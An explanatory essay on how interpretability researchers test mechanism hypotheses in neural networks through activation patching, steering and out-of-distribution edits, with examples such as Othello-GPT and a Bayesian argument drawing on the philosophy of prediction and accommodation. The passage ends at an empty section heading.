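# Testing mechanism hypotheses in neural networks with interventions unseen in training

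## What is a mechanism hypothesis, and how do researchers test one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. These steps need explaining because developers design only the training process, which adjusts the network's parameters (many billions of numbers in a large model) until the outputs are good, and the finished network comes with no description of its own procedure. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hold that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. They describe three steps in this work, which are breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do,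 and testing those hypotheses.

The most direct test is to change some of the network's internal numbers while it runs and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers call such a change an intervention.

### Activations, features and probes

Many of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and is trained to predict the next one. The transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer,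 the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. Because the network is software, a researcher can record any activation exactly and overwrite it during a run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with the study of weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and set the small parts so accurately.

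Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron, one entry in the list, often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the units that copy information between positions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each correspond to one concept. An activation can point along many of these directions at once, strongly or weakly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The feature becomes active when the text refers to the bridge, in several languages and under various descriptions, and when the input is a picture of it.

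To build a probe, a researcher first picks a variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and collects the network's activations on many sentences. The researcher labels each activation with the variable's correct value and trains a small classifier to predict that value from the activation. If the classifier is accurate on sentences that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the variable.

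### The parts of a mechanism hypothesis

A mechanism hypothesis is a claim that the network computes its output through named intermediate variables, with a statement of where each variable sits in the activations. Take a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and never makes a mistake. Someone proposes that it adds *a* and *b* first, keeps *c* to one side, and then adds *c* to the sum. Spelled out, this proposal has

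- intermediate variables: *S*, the sum of the first two numbers, and *w*, a copy of the third;
- functions that link them: *S* = *a* + *b*, *w* = *c*, output = *S* + *w*;
- a map from activations to variables: a place in the network, call it L3, and a rule that assigns to each activation at L3 the value of *S* it stands for.

Without the map the proposal is only a recipe for addition, and nothing inside the network could contradict it.

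The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Geiger and colleagues treat both the network and the hypothesis as causal models, which are sets of variables with functions that compute each variable from the others. The hypothesis has only a few variables, far fewer than the network's thousands or millions of activations. The map, which they call an alignment, assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the hypothesis. The hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables always has the same effect as making the matching change to the activations.

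They also explain how to construct the map by running the same input through the network and the hypothesis. The activation at L3 then represents the value of *S* on that input. If two inputs produce the same activation at L3 but different values of *S*, the map can't be defined, and the hypothesis fails before any intervention.

### Matching outputs and readable variables

The easiest evidence to get for a hypothesis is that it reproduces the network's outputs. For the adding network, this provides almost no support, because adding *b* and *c* first gives the same totals, and so does adding all three numbers in one step. The problem isn't limited to toy examples. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). A person might do such sums by carrying, but the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier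 transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In Geiger and colleagues' formal treatment, behaviour alone amounts to a causal model with two variables, input and output, which doesn't support any account of what happens between them.

If a probe reads *a* + *b* from L3, the sum is present at L3, and a hypothesis that placed it there has passed a test it could have failed. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier paper on the same theory, demonstrates this with an adding network built for the purpose. A probe reads the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from a location that plays no part in producing the answer. In the paper's experiments on BERT, a language model from Google, probes for the hypothesised variables succeeded almost everywhere, but interventions had the predicted effect at only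 a few locations. Probes alone would not have shown which locations those were.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in neuroscience. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those regions predicts how the person will categorise it.

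The remaining evidence comes from changing the variable. If *S* is represented at L3 and the network uses it, then changing the activation at L3 should change the answer by a specific amount.

### Activation patching and interchange interventions

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, gives a simple example with two prompts and three runs of a language model.

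1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and record the activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the recorded one from the source prompt. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation at that place was enough, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts. Researchers repeat the swap across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

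*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique. Geiger and colleagues propose to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. In causal abstraction, though, researchers make the swap in both the network and the hypothesis, then compare the two results. This is a stricter test than the Eiffel Tower example, which shows that something at the chosen place in the network matters, but not whether it represents the landmark, the city, the country or just the word "Paris".

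*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives a simple example of the double swap, using the adding network and the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). On (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis computes *S* = 1 + 2 = 3 and the output 6. On (4, 5, 6), it computes *S* = 4 + 5 = 9 and the output 15. If *S* is set to 9 during the run on (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers then make the same swap in the network by recording the activation at L3 on (4, 5, 6) and writing it into L3 during the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 12. It still outputs 6 if L3 has no effect on the answer, and it outputs 15 if L3 already holds the sum of all three inputs.

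With these numbers, however, the swap cannot distinguish a network that keeps *a* + *b* at L3 from one that keeps *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* there. Each number in the second input is 3 more than its counterpart in the first, so replacing the sum of any two raises the output by 6. A network that kept *b* + *c* would answer 1 + 11 = 12, and one that kept *a* + *c* would answer 10 + 2 = 12. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an introduction to the method, uses (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6) instead, for which the three mechanisms predict 14, 12 and 13, respectively. A correct prediction supports a hypothesis only against rivals that predicted something else, so researchers need to choose edits for which the rival predictions differ.

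One swap is also only one data point. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and hypothesis give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tried)

When a task is small enough, researchers can test every possible swap. Geiger and colleagues use a task with four slots, each holding one of three shapes, where the answer is "true" if the two pairs of shapes both match or both differ. This gives 81 inputs, and so 6,561 ways to choose one input to run and one to borrow activations from. A network whose weights they set by hand agrees with the hypothesis on every swap. For a large language model, researchers can only test a sample of swaps, and the agreement is seldom perfect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore describes the aim for such models as approximate abstraction, which is a matter of degree.

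If the borrowed activations always come from the input the network is already running on, the intervention changes nothing, and interchange accuracy is the same as behavioural accuracy, the network's ordinary accuracy on outputs. When they come from different inputs, Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect behavioural accuracy but imperfect interchange accuracy, which means it gives the right answers without reaching them in the way the hypothesis claims.

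### Injection

In injection, the researcher constructs an activation value by adding or switching on the direction for a chosen concept, instead of copying a value from a real run as in patching. The researcher first finds the direction, for instance with a method that breaks activations down into features. They then run an unrelated prompt and, at a chosen layer, either add a multiple of that direction to the activation or hold the feature at a fixed strength. The later layers compute as usual, and the researcher checks whether the concept appears in the output where the hypothesis predicts it.

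Beckmann and Queloz recount how Anthropic's researchers tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way, holding it at ten times the maximum it reaches in normal operation. Asked about its physical form, the model normally replied that it had none, but with the feature held at that strength, it claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is a causal lever which the system uses in producing its output. It is hard to dispute that the feature is a causal lever, but the experiment doesn't establish that the system uses it, since no text ever drives the feature that high, and such strong activation may work differently from the weaker activation that occurs normally.

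### What an intervention leaves open

Even a well-behaved intervention can mislead researchers about what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs). For example, briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch impairs its singing immediately, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers. The brief silencing disrupted circuits further along, so the impaired singing did not reveal the region's own role.

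Networks show a related effect, in which later components can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, to a degree that depends on the input. An unchanged output after patching is therefore ambiguous. *PatchLens* treats it as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the patched component may have held that information and later layers may have compensated for its removal. Results also depend on how researchers measure success and how they corrupt the input. To address these problems, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation in advance and deriving several predictions from it about which downstream quantities should change, in what direction, and which should stay the same.

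A further difficulty arises when the researcher puts in a value that no input produces. Suppose the adding network only ever received digits from 0 to 9. The swap above sets *a* + *b* to 9 and leaves *c* at 3, a combination that the input (4, 5, 3) also produces. If the researcher instead writes into L3 an activation meant to represent *a* + *b* = 25, no two digits add up to that sum. The hypothesis still predicts an output of 28, but the map does not cover this case, because Geiger and colleagues define it only for activations that some input produces. To run the test, the researcher has to guess how to extend the map, for example by assuming that each extra unit of the sum shifts the activation by the same step in the same direction.

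Researchers have run tests of this kind on real networks. In one network, trained on the board game Othello, they edited the internal record of the board to show positions that legal play cannot reach. Suppose the adding network does answer 28. This could be unusually strong support for the hypothesis, because the network can hardly have memorised the answer to a sum it never met. But the edited activation is so unlike any the network normally produces that it may have set off some other part of the network, which happened to give the right number. Does it matter, then, whether the edit is one the network could have met?

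## In what ways can an intervention be new?

An edit can differ from anything in training in several respects, and researchers often call all of them "out of distribution". For example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of legal moves, then edited its activations so that a probe read a different board from them. Legal play can reach half of their 2,000 target boards, and they describe the other half as "by definition far from anything encountered in the training distribution". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the experiment with a simpler edit and also equate "unreachable by legal play" with "out of distribution". But the rules of Othello apply to boards, whereas the network computes with activations.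 An unreachable board may correspond to an activation very close to those that ordinary games produce, and a researcher can write a legal board into the network with an activation unlike any of them.

### Definitions

Take one layer and one token position, and let X be the set of permitted inputs. For Othello-GPT this is every legal sequence of moves, including those that the training data happened to omit. For an input x, h(x) is the activation at the chosen place, r(x) is everything else that later layers can read (such as the activations at other positions), and s(x) is the state that the hypothesis assigns to x, such as the board after the moves in x. Then

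- N = {h(x) : x in X} is the set of natural activations;
- J = {(h(x), r(x)) : x in X} is the set of natural activations paired with their natural surroundings;
- S = {s(x) : x in X} is the set of reachable states.

In an intervention, the researcher runs the network on x and replaces h(x) with a vector a, chosen to represent a state s*. Such a test can involve five kinds of novelty:

- New input: x is not in the training data. It may still be permitted, like a legal game that nobody included, or it may fall outside X, like a game with an illegal move.
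- New context: a is in N, but the pair (a, r(x)) is not in J.
- Unreachable state: s* is not in S.
- Off-manifold activation: a is not in N. (The "manifold" is the region that natural activations occupy.)
- Use-novelty: the researcher did not use the result of the edit to build or tune the hypothesis.

Only use-novelty concerns the researcher's procedure. The other four concern the network and its inputs.

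### Measuring distance from natural activations

Researchers only ever record a sample of N, so they can't check whether a vector belongs to it, and they measure distance instead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, fits a Gaussian distribution to the natural activations of each component. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

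where μ is the mean of the activations and Σ their covariance. This counts roughly how many standard deviations a lies from the mean, allowing for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. By default the library flags any activation with D above 2. That is a sensible limit for a single number but much too strict for a long vector, because small deviations add up across the entries. A vector of 512 entries, the size in Othello-GPT, has a D of about √512 ≈ 23 even when it comes from the fitted distribution itself.

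Whether an intervention counts as new can also depend on the measure used. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that push Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, towards stating higher or lower confidence in its answers. The stronger setting adds a vector 15% as long as the activation. The resulting activations have ordinary lengths but unusual directions. Their cosine similarity to the original activations is 0.992 or 0.994, while 90% of natural pairs fall between 0.998 and 1. The paper nevertheless describes this setting as free of out-of-distribution effects.

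*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison, checking whether the edited activation lies among the natural activations of the state it is supposed to represent. An activation that is natural for one board therefore counts as divergent if a researcher uses it to represent another.

### How the kinds come apart

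An input can be new without anything else being new. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on games from which they had removed one of the four possible opening moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree. On sequences it had not seen, its top predicted move was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on all openings. They did not edit any activations, and the boards may not have been new either, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

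Illegal inputs can produce activations that look fairly ordinary by one measure and clearly different by another, even though they come from the network's own unedited computation. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studied games that contain an illegal move, such as a disc placed on an occupied square, and measured how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. A detector based on these shifts ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes at the same layer separate legal from illegal moves accurately.

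Flipping an Othello disc can produce an unreachable board with only a small change in the activation. Nanda and colleagues train a linear probe that reads each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move. To flip a disc, they add a constant multiple of the probe's direction for the new value to the activation at each layer. At the first layer they edit, the new activation is exactly one such step from a natural one, whether or not the new board is reachable. If the step is about as long as the usual difference between the activations for two boards that differ in one disc, the edited activation for an unreachable board can be as close to natural activations as the one for a reachable board.

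The reverse case, an off-manifold activation for an ordinary state, is common in steering, the usual name for injection when the aim is to change behaviour. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment is one example, since the bridge is an ordinary topic and only the strength of the feature was unusual. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far function vectors exceed natural strength. A function vector is an average of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. The researchers scramble the demonstrations in a prompt, then add the vector to see whether the model does the task anyway. In a Llama model, the vector that worked was 26 times as long as the median natural difference between activations on scrambled and correct prompts. In a Qwen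 model, on a different task, it was 77 times as long. At full length, the vectors had 82% and 54% of the effect of patching in the correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer, but less than 2% when shrunk to the natural length.

An activation can also leave N without any scaling. Grant and colleagues imagine that the natural activations for one state fill a disc of radius *r*. Take two of these activations, at (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) from the centre. Patching the first coordinate of the first into the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the disc. The proof extends to every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

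An intervention creates a new context when it inserts a natural activation that doesn't fit the activations around it. Shih and colleagues took the last-token activation from a correct prompt and patched it into the run on the scrambled prompt at a single layer. This had 1.4% of the reference effect in Qwen and none in Llama, possibly because later layers still read the scrambled demonstrations from earlier positions. Li and colleagues expected a similar problem in Othello-GPT, so they repeated their edit at every layer from a chosen one to the last. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that the natural unit of state in a transformer is the activations of all tokens at a given layer, whereas the Othello edit changes only the last token, at several layers. The earlier positions still encode a move list that leads to the old board, so even edits to reachable boards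 put an activation in a new context.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) helps show how much a mismatch can matter. Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, and researchers use the resulting loss in performance to measure the component's importance. Li and Janson attribute that loss to deletion, which removes information the network needed, and spoofing, in which the replacement either makes the network treat the input as a different one or contradicts what the remaining components carry. They find the constant replacement that does the least damage and attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which it has to complete "Mary gave the apple to" with the other person's name. For the median component, the best constant did only 17.7% of the damage done by substituting the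 component's output on a random other sentence. Most of the damage from that substitution therefore came from spoofing, even though the substituted output is natural in itself. Some of the spoofing consistently made the network treat the input as a different one, for example one with other names, so the remaining 82.3% is an upper limit on the share of damage caused by conflicting information.

An edit can work even when it contradicts the context. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to track a state with eight possible values and write it out after every move. They then changed the model's internal value at one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state rather than the written one in 80% of test cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. Random edits of the same rank had this effect in about 2%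 of cases.

### Novelty for the hypothesis

The idea of use-novelty comes from the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers counted a consequence of a theory as a prediction only if nobody had yet verified it when the theory was built. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, recounts how philosophers dropped this timing requirement and asked instead whether the scientist had used the evidence to build the theory. By that standard, the result of an edit to a network can test a hypothesis, however old the result is, as long as the researcher didn't use it to build or adjust the hypothesis.

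An intervention that is new to the network may not be a new test of the hypothesis. Distributed alignment search, a method that Grant and colleagues examine, learns which directions in the activation correspond to which variable by training on the outcomes of swaps. Success on those swaps is weak evidence for the hypothesis, even if the activations were new to the network, so researchers evaluate the method on held-out swaps. Conversely, the swap of *a* + *b* in the first section's adding network produces a state that an ordinary input also produces, but the result is still use-novel if the researcher formed the hypothesis from probes alone.

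Most real tests fall in between. Li and colleagues trained their probes only to read boards, never on the effects of edits, so the edits could have failed to change the predicted moves. But they tried several starting layers and highlighted the one that gave the fewest errors, so their best error rate partly reflects tuning.

### Common methods compared

None of the methods in the table changes the input, and all of them create some new context because part of the run still reflects the original input. The table therefore leaves out the columns for input and context. A feature swap turns one feature down and another up.

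| Method | Unreachable state | Off-manifold activation | Use-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | No state intended | Often, and by a large distance | Yes, unless the result helped to choose the component |
| Mean or resample ablation | No state intended | Less often; a whole resampled activation is natural | As for zero ablation |
| Patching a whole activation | Only if the rest of the state sits elsewhere | No | Yes, if the hypothesis came first |
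| Patching part of an activation | Possible | Often | Not for swaps used to find the part |
| Steering | Seldom intended | Grows with the strength | Reduced if the researcher tuned the strength on the same behaviour |
| Feature swap | Possible | Grows with the strength | Reduced if the researcher tuned the strength on the same behaviour |
| Probe-guided edit | Yes, if the researcher chooses one | Depends on the size of the step | Yes, if the probe learned only to read |

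The contrast between the types of ablation follows *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which warns that setting activations to zero can take a model far from its usual activations and prefers means and resampled values. A mean can be unnatural too. If activations lie on a ring, for example, their average falls in the empty middle. Grant and colleagues measured how far edited activations lie from natural ones for steering with mean-difference vectors and for partial patching with distributed alignment search. In both cases the distance was larger than between two samples of natural activations. The same was true when they only rebuilt an activation from its features, without changing any of them. For feature swaps the strength matters most, as some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

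### Which kinds give a test its force

Use-novelty is necessary because a researcher who adjusts a hypothesis until it matches a result has not tested the hypothesis with that result. An unreachable state helps in a different way, by ruling out rival hypotheses that make the same predictions for every reachable state. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the adding network, which receives only digits, has stored the answer for each of the 19 × 10 = 190 combinations of *a* + *b* and *c*. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the addition hypothesis for all 190, so no swap that leads to a reachable state can distinguish the two. Setting *a* + *b* to 25 can, because the stored list has no entry for that sum and so gives no reason to expect the 28 that the addition hypothesis predicts.

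New inputs do less to distinguish between hypotheses, since every hypothesis that gets the right answers predicts the same output. An edit is informative only if it separates a variable from the things that normally accompany it, so some new context is unavoidable. Moving an activation further off-manifold mostly adds risk. For example, the addition hypothesis predicts 28 regardless of the length of the vector that represents 25, so lengthening the vector rules out no more rival hypotheses. It also makes the edit more likely to activate parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

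Hypotheses about unusual activations are an exception. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher might want to push activations along a direction that supposedly has no effect, to check that it has none. They also describe off-manifold changes that are harmless to many claims because they don't affect any later layer.

### Can a state be unreachable without an off-manifold activation?

If the edited activation contains the whole state, an activation a that stands for an unreachable state must lie outside N. Otherwise a = h(x) for some permitted x, and under the hypothesis, a stands for s(x), which is reachable by definition. How far a lies outside N depends on what makes the state unreachable.

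If the state is spread over several activations, the distance can be zero at each one even though the state as a whole is unreachable. Suppose the adding network keeps *a* + *b* at L3 and *c* somewhere else, and only receives inputs in which *c* is at least as large as *a* + *b*. A researcher records L3 on (4, 5, 9) and patches it into the run on (1, 2, 3). The network now holds a sum of 9 and a *c* of 3. Each activation is natural, but no permitted input produces both together, so only the context is new.

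When one activation holds the whole state, an edited activation can still be close to natural ones if the state combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Every square of an edited Othello board may have a colour it often has in legal games, even though the arrangement is impossible. Verifying that the activation is close enough is harder. Grant and colleagues propose keeping edits natural by pulling them towards the average of natural activations that share the target state, but an unreachable state has no such activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) replaces the usual straight-line edit with a path along a surface fitted to natural activations, but this only reaches states on the surface. A workable substitute is to check one variable at a time, by comparing the edited part of the activation with the same part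 in games where the edited square has its new colour.

Even this check fails when the value never occurs. Nanda and colleagues note that the four centre squares of an Othello board are never empty. A probe therefore has no examples from which to learn how the network represents an empty centre square, and a researcher who wants to erase a centre disc has to guess, as with the sum of 25 in the adding network.

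## Why would a correct prediction about a new intervention count for more?

For the adding network, an edit to a sum that no digits produce was the only way to tell addition from a stored list of answers. The general argument for such edits has four steps:

1. Many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour on natural inputs.
2. Some of these mechanisms would respond differently if a researcher edited the activations.
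3. A result supports a hypothesis to the extent that the result was unlikely under its rivals.
4. A correct prediction about an edit on which the rivals disagree therefore supports a hypothesis more than reproduced behaviour does.

### How many mechanisms fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit very small networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They ran every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to output, as if it were the whole network, and 85 circuits computed XOR without error. They then looked for every way to interpret the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neurons' activations.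 They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also searched from the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, yet found 159 mappings between neurons and variables with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. So the ambiguity remains even among hypotheses that pass every swap.

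In further experiments, the researchers varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit counts are lower limits because they skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

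These numbers probably overstate the problem for larger models. Méloux and colleagues count two mappings of the same algorithm to different neurons as incompatible, but a network can keep the same variable in two places. XOR also has only four inputs and one binary output, so a wrong hypothesis will often predict the right answer after a swap just by luck. When they trained a network on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates. A language model has to fit far more tasks into its parameters. But a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone.

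### Where the rivals disagree

Suppose two researchers agree that an XOR network first computes P = *a* OR *b* and Q = *a* AND *b*, and agree on where it stores each one. One thinks the network outputs 1 only when P is 1 and Q is 0. The other thinks it outputs 1 whenever P and Q differ. The four possible inputs produce only three states (both 0, both 1, and P = 1 with Q = 0), and the two accounts agree on the output for each. No input produces the fourth state, P = 0 with Q = 1, because Q is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1, and then P is 1 too. In that state the first researcher predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. They can test this by running the network on (0, 0) and patching in the activation for Q from the run on (1, 1).

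Rival hypotheses like these usually agree on ordinary inputs, because researchers discard any hypothesis that gets those outputs wrong before they start comparing mechanisms. Some still disagree about swaps between ordinary inputs, as the three accounts of the adding network did in the first section.

Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that follows the same logic. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. Each half might sustain this activity by itself, the two halves might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. Experimenters briefly silenced one half, which disrupted its activity, but it quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. This suggested that either half can maintain the activity and that each can restore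 it in the other.

Some rival hypotheses make the same predictions for every possible experiment, so no intervention can distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

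### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule makes the third step of the argument, the one about unlikely results, exact. If E is a result and H₁ and H₂ are the only two hypotheses, then

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The factor in the first square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the result was under H₁ than under H₂. In this example, H₁ is the hypothesis that the adding network adds, and H₂ is the hypothesis that it looks up stored answers. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. The numbers in this example are invented.

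Suppose that the network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs, and that this result has a probability of 0.99 under H₁ and 0.95 under H₂, since a stored list might have a few gaps. The probability of H₁ becomes

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

Next, a researcher sets *a* + *b* to 25, leaves *c* at 3, and gets 28. Say this has a probability of 0.8 under H₁, because the researcher may have guessed wrongly how the network would represent 25, and 0.05 under H₂, because a lookup would give 28 only by luck. Then

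(0.51 × 0.8) / (0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94.

The table adds two other possible outcomes, each starting from 0.51.

| Result | Probability under H₁ | Probability under H₂ | Likelihood ratio | New probability of H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel edit gives 28 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.94 |
| Novel edit gives something else | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Correct result on a novel edit about which both hypotheses agree | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.53 |

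In the last row, the edit is just as new to the network, but the probabilities barely change because both hypotheses predict the same result. A test that could raise the probability to 0.94, as in the first row, could also have lowered it to 0.18, as in the second.

It would take 68 independent behavioural results, each with a ratio of 0.99/0.95, to match the one successful edit. The results wouldn't be independent, because if the stored list covers every ordinary sum, each further correct answer is nearly certain under both hypotheses and adds almost no evidence.

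The 0.05 is the most doubtful number because it depends on H₂ being the only alternative. It would be too low if, for instance, the edit could produce 28 through a hidden pathway. Researchers who report a striking result from a novel edit are in effect claiming that every serious rival hypothesis made that result improbable, including rivals nobody has thought of yet.

### Prediction and accommodation

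This calculation doesn't depend on when the researcher thought of the hypothesis, or on whether they already knew the result. Many people have believed, however, that evidence supports a theory more strongly if it turns up after someone has proposed the theory. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce, Duhem and Popper among them. Philosophers contrast such predictions with accommodations, where the theorist builds the theory to fit evidence they already have.

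According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we hadn't known the theory. He thought that Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis made no such predictions, because their supporters could adjust the explanation to suit any outcome. But Popper also denied that evidence can make a theory even probable, so it is hard to see why, on his own terms, passing a risky test should be a reason to accept a theory.

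Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep, and a protective belt of auxiliary claims that they revise when a prediction fails. A revision is progress only if it makes new predictions and some of them succeed. A mechanism hypothesis can have the same structure. If an edit doesn't have the predicted effect, the researcher can keep the claim that the network computes *a* + *b* and revise the claim about which layer holds the sum. By Lakatos's standard, this revision counts in the hypothesis's favour only if the new version correctly predicts the result of an edit that the old version got wrong or didn't cover.

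Popper and Lakatos both judged novelty by what people knew at the time, whereas use-novelty depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but Einstein didn't use it to build the theory, so it counts as use-novel. Critics such as Jarrett Leplin object that this only replaces dates with the theorist's state of mind, which has no bearing on whether a theory is true.

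John Worrall argues that whether evidence was used to build a theory matters only as a sign of the logical relation between the two. In his account, a theory has a core claim and some free parameters. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, leaves open the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. This pattern then supports the theory with the wavelength filled in, but only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. If the completed theory then predicts the result of another experiment, that result supports the core claim too.

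This account also applies to interventions. Suppose the core claim is that a network computes *a* + *b* before adding *c*, and the free parameter is the direction in the activations that represents the sum. If a researcher uses the outcomes of swaps to find that direction, those outcomes support the claim about the direction only if there is other evidence that the network computes the sum. A correct prediction about a swap that the researcher did not use to find the direction supports both claims.

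Deborah Mayo argues that a test's value depends on its severity. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. She points out that a hypothesis built to fit the data can sometimes meet this standard. If a teacher averages a class's test scores and proposes the result as the class's mean score, the hypothesis comes from the data, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. Searching through many possible hypotheses can make a test less severe. One study compared many infant experiences with many later traits and found some strong correlations, as such a study probably would by chance alone. A search through a network's layers has the same weakness. If a wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing at any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance that it passes at one or more of 30 layers is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The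 main complaint against Mayo is that she defines severity differently in the two kinds of case. She accepts that there are two versions but maintains that they express one idea.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a fault only when the theorist's method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their reasoning through a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

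score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with more parameters has to fit the data correspondingly better to earn the same score. If someone proposes a theory after seeing only part of the data and it then predicts the rest, that is a sign that they didn't overfit. But if we can calculate the scores of two theories directly, knowing who predicted what adds nothing. For interpretability, this means that the search for a direction deserves as much scrutiny as the result. To pick one direction in an activation with 512 entries, a researcher has to fix 511 free numbers, and that is one of the simplest maps in use.

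### Is only the likelihood relevant?

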